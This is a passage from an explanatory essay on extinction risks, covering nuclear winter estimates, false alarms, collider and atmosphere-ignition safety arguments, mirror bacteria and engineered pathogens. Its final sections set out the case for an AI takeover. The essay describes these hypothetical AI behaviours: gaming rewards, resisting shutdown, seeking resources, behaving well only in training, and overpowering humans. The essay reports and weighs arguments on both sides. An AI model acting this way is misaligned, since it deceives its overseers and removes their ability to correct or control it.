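Some of the famine scenarios look extreme given these numbers. India and Pakistan together have 360 warheads, too few for the scenario in which they drop 500 on each other's cities. They could drop 250, but the scenario with 2.1 billion deaths assumes that each explodes with nearly seven times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US-Russia scenario puts 4,400 weapons on cities, more than all nine nuclear states had deployed at the start of 2026. The National Academies suggest that future studies of a large war use 2,000 detonations, and they think a state would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. The figure of 5 billion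 dead is therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction, even if the assumptions about soot are right.

The US and Russia could deploy more, because no treaty now limits them. New START, in force since 2011, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described no talks. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington had turned this down because it wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

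In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to cutting their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the US and Russia.

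Without the treaty's limit and inspections, each side has to guess what the other is building, which gives both a reason to build more. That could make a war larger, but nobody can say whether the end of the treaty has changed the chance of one starting, or by how much.

### What false alarms can tell us

About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, most of them American and Russian, according to SIPRI figures reported by The News. Leaders could launch these within minutes, which leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

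There have been several such warnings. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a huge Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, saw no missiles and called off the alert. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

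It is tempting to count such incidents and conclude that war must be likely. To do this, one needs the number of serious alarms and crises, N, over a period of T years, and the chance q that any one of them leads to war:

**yearly chance of war ≈ (N ÷ T) × q**

Historians can count N, though governments have surely kept some incidents secret. But no alarm has yet led to nuclear war, so the record gives only an upper limit for q. By the 10% standard used for natural extinction, that limit is about 2.3 ÷ N. Putting that into the formula cancels N and leaves 2.3 ÷ T. The upper limit on the yearly chance of war is therefore about 2.8%, or 1 in 35, whether there were 20 alarms or 200. Counting the 81 years alone gives the same limit.

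Near misses can therefore make the estimate more precise only if someone judges from the details how close each one came to war. Suppose there were 20 serious incidents. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in war, the yearly risk was about 0.5%. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, the yearly risk was about 2.5%, and the world had a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without war. The record fits either figure. One historian may conclude that one man's good sense prevented a war in 1983, while another concludes that a single sensor was faulty and that several more people and checks still stood between it and a launch.

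Survivorship bias is less of a problem here than it was for natural extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave plenty of people to record it, so the lack of one in the historical record is evidence about how likely one is. A harder problem is that the risk has surely changed over time, so an average over 81 years may not be a good estimate of next year's risk. Leaders set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, and more countries now have the bomb.

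Studying near misses is probably more useful for prevention. It shows which parts of a warning system fail, and that it helps to have a second, independent sensor and someone willing to distrust the first.

### After the death of most people

In Xia and colleagues' worst case, about 1.4 billion people, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion, would still have food at the end of the second year. Subtracting everyone killed by the bombs leaves about 1 billion, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. This would be by far the worst disaster in human history, but humanity would still be a long way from extinction.

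Many of the survivors would be in the southern hemisphere. In the second year of the worst case, Australia's major crop harvest and sea catch together are 24% higher than normal because its wheat grows better in the cooler weather. This result may be too optimistic, because the crop model treats all wheat as spring wheat and Australia would also face a large influx of refugees and a shortage of imported fuel.

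Sharing the worst-case food supply unequally would help the species survive, because some people would get enough to live. If it were shared equally, each person would get about 1,080 kilocalories a day, less than the roughly 1,145 a body uses at rest, and everyone would eventually starve.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has looked at what could happen to the survivors of such a collapse and thinks that direct extinction would require an extraordinarily high death toll. One reason is that a small population would inherit the supplies of a large one, which would give people a "grace period" to learn to farm and make what they need. Another is that catastrophes affect some places more than others, and scattered groups of survivors would not all die out together.

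Scattering survivors could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. If 100 separate groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But their fates would not be fully independent, because a nuclear winter would darken the sky over all 100 groups at once. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it lasted long enough to kill every group would be far greater than 1 in 38,000. Survivors are safest when they also differ in climate, food and distance from the fighting.

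People could also produce food that needs little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, some bacteria turn methane or hydrogen into protein, and factories can make sugar from plant fibre. Seaweed needs some light but tolerates cold. Xia and colleagues leave all of these out of their estimates. They think such foods could save many lives if production were already running, but that switching to them in time for the second year would be hard. That difficulty is a serious obstacle to feeding 5 billion people but a much smaller one to avoiding extinction, since food for a few hundred thousand people in several places might be enough.

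Rodriguez also offered rough guesses of the chance of extinction at different levels of population loss. A curve drawn through them gives an average chance of about 0.9% for a nuclear war that kills between 10% and 95% of humanity. Above 95%, the average rises to about 43%, but the curve has to reach 100% when nobody is left, so much of that figure depends on how one draws the last stretch. For wars that kill less than 10%, the curve gives a 1 in 1,700 chance of extinction, which is hard to believe.

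No historical case comes close to testing these guesses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and states and farming carried on, but the plague left the survivors' climate and tools intact. Recovery is even harder to judge. Descendants of the survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild industry within a few centuries, or they might struggle because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and metal ores.

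### Multiplying the steps

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supplies for such catastrophes, has put the steps together in a personal estimate:

**1.31% × 4.22% × 1 in 1,000,000 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year**

The factors are the yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, the chance that the world then has too little food for everyone, and the chance that humanity then dies out. The result is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. (Grilo's final figure is about a hundred times lower still, because it also takes into account how rarely past wars have killed very large shares of the population.)

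The annual figure of 1.31% has the best support. It comes from a January 2024 forecast on the website Metaculus that put the chance of a wartime detonation before 2050 at 29%. The historical rate is almost the same, since nuclear weapons were used in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, or 1.27%. One event is little evidence, but the figure is below the upper limit of 2.8% and is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

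Grilo's 4.22% estimate combines physics and judgement. Grilo simulated a million wars, using Metaculus forecasts for the number of detonations and the share of them aimed at cities, and counted the wars that produced at least 84 million tonnes of soot. According to Xia and colleagues' figures, below that level the remaining food could still feed everyone if it were shared equally.

The dispute over smoke matters greatly here. Grilo took one estimate of soot per kiloton from each side, and the higher is 68 times the lower. At the average yield in the simulations, about 320 bombs on cities would cross the threshold under the higher estimate, while the lower one would require about 22,000, far more than exist. If the Los Alamos team is right, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the risk of extinction by this route.

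The last factor is almost pure judgement. Grilo reasons that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction in any one year. But that rate is for ordinary times, and we can learn little from it about a species that has just lost most of its food. Luke Oman, Robock's co-author, guessed that the chance of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The curve based on Rodriguez's guesses gives almost 1 in 100, although for a broader range of wars.

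Keeping the first two factors and changing only the last gives these results for a century:

| Chance of extinction if food runs short | Risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Grilo) | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (Oman's upper guess) | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 in 100 (close to the curve from Rodriguez's guesses) | 1 in 1,800 |

Whether nuclear war is a bigger extinction risk than an asteroid can depend on the value chosen for the last factor. If that value is 1 in 100, nuclear war is at least 80 times as dangerous as the impacts that could disrupt photosynthesis, whose risk is at most 1 in 150,000 per century. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, nuclear war could be the smaller risk.

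## How scientists have judged dangers from untried inventions

An untried invention has no record of accidents, so scientists have to work out its dangers in advance. Physicists did this for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. Biologists are now doing it for a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he suggested that the bomb's heat might make hydrogen atoms in air and water fuse into helium, which would release more heat and cause more fusion. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, as later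 saying that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report. The first bomb had been tested the year before, so the decision to test it relied on earlier versions of the work.

The calculation compares how fast air gains energy from fusing nuclei with how fast it loses energy as radiation from fast-moving electrons. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and the fire goes out if this ratio is above 1.

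Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei, the main worry in air, react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees.

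The factor of 1.6 is the margin that remains after the pessimistic assumptions, and no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The fire would have to start in a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, even if all of it were consumed and all its energy went into the air. The first test device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger volume of hot air, collisions between light and electrons would remove even more energy.

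"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" mentioned a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way than the one it analyzed. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies, which there is no obvious way to turn into a probability. States have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, the largest of about 50 megatons, without igniting the air.

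### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A reader wrote to a science magazine to ask whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such disputes, describes the other leading fear, the strangelet. This is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might pull in nuclei and convert them until the whole planet had become strange matter. A third fear was that a collision could tip empty space into a lower energy state, and that the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.

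Physicists could not settle the strangelet question from theory alone because their models of strange matter gave widely different answers. They looked for a natural version of the experiment and found one in cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike everything in space. The LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, points out that some cosmic rays have been hitting the atmosphere for billions of years at higher energies than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva can reach. The earlier *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* uses the example of the Moon, which has survived the same bombardment of its bare surface.

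The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates flies off at great speed and has little time to react with matter. Two beams meeting head-on could create something slow enough to stay. To address this, one team estimated how often cosmic rays collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made there would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside new stars, and dangerous ones would make the stars explode. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

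Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments to assess the danger from black holes at the LHC. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have left similar ones trapped in the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense dead stars that astronomers can see are very old. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) praise this structure in *Probing the Improbable* because each argument still applies if the one before it fails.

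They also describe a mistake in the safety argument for RHIC, which relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies without allowing for the fact that nobody lives on a destroyed planet to report it. The same problem affects the fossil record of human survival. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

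### When the argument itself may be wrong

The RHIC mistake did no harm, but Ord and his co-authors use it to make a general point about very small calculated risks. A safety study gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. To find the probability of disaster overall, one also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed:

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

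X is the disaster, and A is the statement that the argument is sound. P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is the figure in the study. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Take a study that calculates a risk of one in a billion, and suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is, suppose the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. Then

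**P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001**

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the study's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. By this reasoning, a number that small can't be anyone's real degree of confidence, because the chance of an error somewhere in the physics is so much larger.

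The chance that the study is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet estimate involved about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

The Los Alamos physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo test were experts who knew how much depended on predicting its yield correctly, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

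The formula is less alarming than it first looks because the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The table holds the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

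A flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument for RHIC, they still found the risk to be tiny. Ord and colleagues reply that someone has to justify a low probability of disaster in the case where the safety argument is flawed, and that the LHC's defenders had not done so. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, that probability would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for that confidence, and wanted specialists from outside physics to help assess the probability.

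They apply the same doubt to their own paper. Even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that safety studies should be taken at face value would put the risk in the first example at about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Evolution cannot produce one by small steps, so one will exist only if people make it.

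The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two university projects that aimed to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against creating such cells. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that one of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells herself.

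The argument in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that biological molecules recognise each other by shape. The immune systems of people, other animals and plants might therefore largely fail to notice or clear mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might leave them alone. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water like an invasive species, and go on infecting people and crops from there. The scientists, most of whom were sceptical at first, write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

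Scientists warning about mirror bacteria give no probability of catastrophe, and saying they "cannot rule out" one is much weaker than forecasting it. Their case still differs from that of the atomic bomb, for which Teller and his colleagues made the worst assumptions they could and found that a fusion reaction in the atmosphere would die out. The worst assumptions about mirror bacteria lead to catastrophe, and most of the experiments that could replace those assumptions with measurements have not been done.

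Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. The scientists who issued the warning had already considered mirror antibiotics, and thought they might protect some people but that nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. That seems right about wild plants and animals, but it leaves open how many humans would die, which is what matters for extinction.

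Participants disagreed about the threat from mirror organisms at a workshop that the US National Academies held in September 2025 and published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One pointed out that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing, and others questioned whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. The workshop was not meant to reach a consensus.

Scientists who consider mirror bacteria dangerous have mostly responded with restraint. Two of the scientists who issued the warning wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In March 2026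 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, calling for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the technology is ready.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, say action is urgent because there are few reliable warning signs before mirror life is created, and the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work with China in particular. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, write that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

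So far the restraint is largely voluntary. In July 2026 a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still only under discussion. Researchers also disagree about which work should be off limits. Some would forbid making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, while others think it would be a useful tool and still far from a living cell.

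### Engineered pathogens as the main rival to AI

Mirror bacteria are an extreme case of the wider danger of diseases that people have altered or designed. Such diseases are probably the strongest rival to AI among human-made extinction risks. Both of Bill Joy's contrasts with nuclear weapons apply to them, because a pathogen copies itself and making one requires no rare materials. Think Global Health notes that the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa both pursued biological weapons in secret, and laboratories have accidents even at high levels of containment.

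Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made the best-known case for spending on biosecurity in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They estimated the risk of extinction in three ways: a survey of experts, a chain of probabilities beginning with a laboratory accident, and an extrapolation from deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks. The results differed by orders of magnitude. For the second method, they simply assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic caused by the accident would lead to extinction. The estimates for nuclear war have the same weakness, because their last factor was also almost pure judgement. The paper's main conclusion was that even the lowest of its estimates would justify spending much more on prevention.

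Later assessments have, if anything, taken the danger more seriously. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord ranked engineered pandemics second only to misaligned AI among threats to humanity's future. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think mirror life might do far more harm than past pandemics and widespread wars.

There are good reasons to doubt that a disease would kill everyone. It would have to reach remote islands, polar stations and peoples who avoid outsiders. People also hide from an outbreak once they learn of it. No known disease has killed everybody in a large population, because some people resist infection or recover. Survivors would be better off than after a nuclear winter, because the sun would still shine, stores would be full of food and most machines would still work. Scattered groups would be safer too, because a virus, unlike smoke in the stratosphere, has to reach each one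 separately.

Some of these reasons apply less to a designed pathogen than to a natural one. A natural pathogen that kills all its hosts tends to die out with them, which limits how deadly it can evolve to be, but a human designer isn't bound by that limit. Mirror bacteria could also reach isolated people if they lived in soil and water instead of spreading only from person to person. Very few people would want to kill everyone, including themselves, but it could also happen by accident. On balance, an engineered pandemic looks more capable of causing collapse than extinction, with mirror life as the most worrying exception. A hostile AI might also use pathogens as a weapon, so the two risks could overlap.

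### Why AI has no equivalent calculation

The bomb calculation worked because a few measurable quantities decided the outcome, and physics limited the most dangerous one, the reaction rate, since nuclei cannot react more often than they collide. Nobody knows of a similar quantity for AI. Researchers can measure what a system does in tests, but they have no equation for calculating what level of ability or kind of training would lead a machine to escape human control. Unlike the nitrogen in the bomb calculation, an AI system may also behave differently when people watch it or try to restrain it.

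The cosmic-ray argument has no counterpart either. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like those in a collider for billions of years, but no natural process has produced machines more capable than people.

Mirror life is the closer comparison to AI. In both cases the warning rests on a plausible mechanism, experts disagree, and the experiment that would settle the question is itself the dangerous act. But restraint requires giving up much less for mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. Scientists can therefore keep nearly all the benefits if they stop short of making the bacteria. AI becomes more useful and more profitable as it becomes more capable, and companies are openly competing to improve it. There is also no obvious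 place to stop, since nobody can say in advance which system would be the first that people could not control.

Without a calculation, the probabilities have to come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed numbers because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also considers the objection that anyone could block any project by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, but argues that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

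That answers the objection about tiny probabilities, but it doesn't make the large ones reliable. The flawed-argument formula applies to them too. Doubt about the argument raised the tiny risk estimated for colliders, but it usually lowers the large risk estimated for AI, by an amount that depends on how likely the argument is to be sound. Suppose the argument for an AI catastrophe would, if sound, imply a 50% chance of one. Someone who gives the argument a 1 in 5 chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 1% if it is not, should estimate the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 11%. With a 1 in 50 chance of being sound, the estimate would be about 2%.

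## The argument that AI systems could take control from humans

The case for expecting an AI takeover is a chain of five claims, and the size of the risk depends on how well each of them holds up:

1. People will build machines more capable than themselves.
2. The machines' aims will not reliably be the ones their makers intended.
3. Many different aims would give such machines reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
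4. Machines that tried to take control could succeed.
5. Humans would then survive only if the machines' aims happened to favour it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument much of its present form in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, summarises the book's main concern as the possibility that the step from human-level machines to far more intelligent ones could be very quick, and could produce an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises that together lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment, and put a probability on each premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its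 president, set out the most pessimistic version, in which everybody dies, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### Machines more capable than people

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, though they need not do so at everything. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they model the world well enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans but lacks the third property because it models only the board.

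MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the argument, gives reasons to think that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is easier than growing a larger brain. In Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year.

People might still choose to build only narrow tools. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because a collection of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without any of them planning strategically. But companies want agents that can finish long tasks unattended, and governments fear coming second. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a race in which safety suffers, encouraged by the belief that the first country to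 build such machines could dominate the world. They quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Aims that nobody chose

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise and kind. For example, a program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it improved, but its goal would not change to winning.

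That thesis is only about what is possible. The argument that wrong aims are likely rests on how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing aims into the model directly. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

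Carlsmith describes two ways training can go wrong. The score used to reward a system may be a poor measure of what people want. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even if the score is right, the system may learn to pursue something else. Suppose engineers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. It would then pass every test in which the arrow marks the exit, but could fail if the arrow were moved.

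Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their example of sugar. Humans evolved a sweet tooth because it led them to energy-rich food, but they later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. An AI trained to please people might likewise end up pursuing something far removed from human welfare.

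Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer to pause it, check its progress and try clever test cases. That is a large difference from AI training, provided the engineers can recognise a wrong aim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a condition under which they might not, which is that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. It could then behave well during training simply because good behaviour gets it released.

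The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the familiar examples of wrong aims involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human morality far too well to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, now an old model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

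Defenders reply that understanding a value is different from having it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in an online supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, that a model learns a great deal about the word "kindness" because that helps it predict text, but this does not mean the model will steer towards kindness. Carlsmith made the same distinction in 2021. Thorstad's exchange is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about a model's aims, since a model with nothing to gain from the tumours would give the same answer whatever it cared about.

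### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. An agent can't pursue its goal after somebody switches it off, and money, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything. Following Bostrom, Carlsmith lists five such means: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

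None of this requires feelings or a survival instinct. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which "wants" to win only in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning, whatever its opponent does. It protects its queen because a player with a queen wins more often. A machine working towards a goal in the wider world might protect its power supply in the same way.

OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Because the game was designed so that those objects mattered, the result shows how the effect can arise but not how often it will.

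Power-seeking separates a takeover from an ordinary malfunction. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during storms. People in town B suffer, but engineers can fix the fault. The danger is much greater if the AI also hacks into more computers to improve its planning, or resists attempts to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, since training might produce systems that never consider such plans. But this seems to him "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to understand perfectly well how power would help it and consistently ignore that.

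### From useful power to total power

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad does not dispute the first claim. He also grants that AI systems may seek power in the weak sense of putting themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, as most people do when they take a job.

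The takeover argument depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this *catastrophic goal pursuit*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent with several values may refuse to sacrifice the others for one, however useful the sacrifice would be.

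Some researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a situation as roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of three other states, and four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible assignments. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards, states that leave more options open are at least as good as states that leave fewer.

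Thorstad accepts the theorem but questions what follows from it. Training does not assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road than to help her, but we can't predict how a decently brought-up person will behave by counting them. He also proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. Dreamland would then contain the most options, so by the same theorem most agents should prefer it. Either the danger has an implausibly easy fix, or counting options is a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent will do.

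This seems right about the theorem, from which we can learn a lot about arbitrary goals but very little about trained ones. The informal argument is less vulnerable. Carlsmith had already considered the objection that most humans don't especially seek power, and answered that their restraint is due in large part to their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than the people overseeing it might be able to gain a great deal of power with just as little effort.

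Thorstad could answer that he would leave the cheque alone if picking it up meant ruining everyone else. But he has scruples that evolution and upbringing gave him, and MIRI holds that developers do not know how to put anything equivalent into a machine. The dispute is therefore about the machines' aims. Instrumental convergence does little harm if training reliably produces something like human scruples, but could be deadly otherwise. Thorstad has shown that the argument needs more than the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong version of the thesis, not that AI systems will be safe.

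### Would they win, and would anyone survive?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a war between humanity and a superintelligence, a machine that outthinks all of humanity together, would resemble a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI's minimum picture of such a machine is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that their overall progress would speed up by less than that, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

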